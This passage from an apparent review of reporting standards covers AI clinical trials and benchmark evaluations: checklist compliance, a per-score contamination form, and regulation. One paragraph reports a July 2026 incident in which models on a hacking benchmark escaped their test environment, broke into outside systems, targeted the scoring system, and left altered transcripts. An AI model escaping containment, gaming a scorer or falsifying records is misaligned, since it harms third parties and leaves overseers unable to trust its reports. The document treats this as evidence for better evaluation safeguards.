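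Compliance looks much worse in newer trials of chatbots and other generative AI. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports and counted an item as reported only if the report answered every question they had derived from it. This rule is stricter than the one Martindale and colleagues used, so the two sets of rates can't be compared directly. The nine reports that cited CONSORT-AI covered 64.0% of the applicable AI items, compared with 46.6% for the rest. Part of this gap may exist because more careful authors are more likely to cite the guideline. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Ko and colleagues found a statistically significant difference for only two of the 14 items.

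No report fully covered the CONSORT-AI item on how the trial handled poor-quality input. The item makes sense for medical scans, which can be too blurred to read, but in most of these trials people typed to a chatbot. Only 27% of reports included the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and the checklist doesn't include it. Better enforcement wouldn't fix either problem, because the checklist needs updating.

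### Before and after a new guideline

Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared reporting in 522 orthopaedics abstracts from before and after the April 2024 publication of TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on AI prediction models. Of these, 214 came from the 18 months before and 308 from the 18 months after.

| What the abstract reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
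| How the study measured performance | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of participants and of outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Uncertainty of the results | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The rise in the second row is 7.2 points, with a margin of error from about −1 to +15, so a useful improvement is still possible. Singh was the only scorer and read only the abstracts. Many authors in the later group had probably planned or submitted their studies before they could have read the guideline.

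A study in another field also found little change. *Reporting of the harms from randomized controlled trials for psoriasis* compared trials from before and after a 2022 guideline on reporting side effects and found no significant overall improvement. The share of trials that reported who had assessed the side effects fell by 19 percentage points.

Reporting standards may take longer to have an effect. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, which introduced CONSORT-AI, the original CONSORT substantially improved trial reports over about two decades. AI benchmarks can become obsolete in much less time.

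Singh thinks journals should require a completed checklist with each submission. The evidence cited for this includes a before-and-after study at a surgical journal and a review protocol, which is a plan and has no results. Requiring checklists is sensible, but these sources give it limited support.

### A separate record for each score

Even a required checklist can show only that authors answered its questions, not that they did the work well. A benchmark's makers also fill in a conference checklist only once, but a system can find the benchmark's answers during any later test. Angulo and colleagues therefore propose a short form to accompany each published score and illustrate the form with a test in clinical genomics.

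| Field | What the evaluator states | Entries in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | The score for each kind of item or patient, with numbers and margins of error | Four groups of cases, each with its size and margin |
| Effort | The software that ran the model, the computing budget and the number of attempts | A fixed software version, one attempt, no retrieval |
| Contamination | Whether the evaluator controlled each of the five routes | Copied items and answers found during the test: controlled. Public sources and familiar patterns: not controlled. Answers published later: unknown |
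| Regeneration | Whether others can produce new items by the same method | No, only the finished items are public |

A program that checks completed forms for weak claims flags this one. The evaluator turned off the network and read the record of the test, but did not monitor whether the system broke out of its test environment. Under the form's rules, the entry for answers found during the test should therefore be "unknown" rather than "controlled".

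Such a breakout has happened at least once, in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some safety settings for the test. It first said the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts, so reading the record alone would not have shown what happened. Angulo and colleagues don't infer from this one case how common such escapes are.

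The form can't prevent false answers, because evaluators fill it in themselves and outsiders often can't check what they write. Its designers haven't yet tested whether authors can complete it correctly or readers understand it.

### Should any of this be compulsory?

The law requires ethics review for some studies, but AI laws contain little about the other safeguards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by up-to-date standard methods and document the results, but it doesn't mention hidden test sets or human baselines. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these developers, from July 2025, gives examples of rigorous evaluation that include keeping test data out of training and respecting canary strings. The Act also has rules on representative test data for high-risk systems, but these don't yet apply to medical devices. California's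 SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks but doesn't specify how to test.

One argument for binding rules is that few authors follow voluntary ones. In Ko and colleagues' review, 46 of the 74 reports named no reporting guideline. Companies also have a commercial reason to leave out unfavourable details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx. STREAM is itself voluntary, but these cases also support making reporting compulsory.

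Reuel and colleagues object to giving authors more checklists to fill in by hand. They argue that these repeat work authors have already done for other documents, and that such paperwork has rarely been widely adopted. Their website instead collects published information automatically, which saves authors time but misses anything unpublished, such as an ethics approval that the authors never mentioned.

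Somebody also has to check the checklist answers, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* that checking one paper by hand can take hours. At even one hour each, a conference with 20,000 submissions would need 20,000 hours. They tested six language models as checkers on 41 trials, and the best, a version of GPT-4, matched published human ratings on 86.5% of items. Newer models would probably do better, but human raters don't fully agree on the right answers. Luo and colleagues' own ratings agreed only moderately with the published ones (kappa = 0.65).

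A conference could require authors to report how many people took a test, who decided that a study needed no ethics review and whether a model could search the web. Authors usually know these facts already, so reporting them would take little work. Requiring the safeguards themselves would take much more work and money, and some benchmarks don't need all four.
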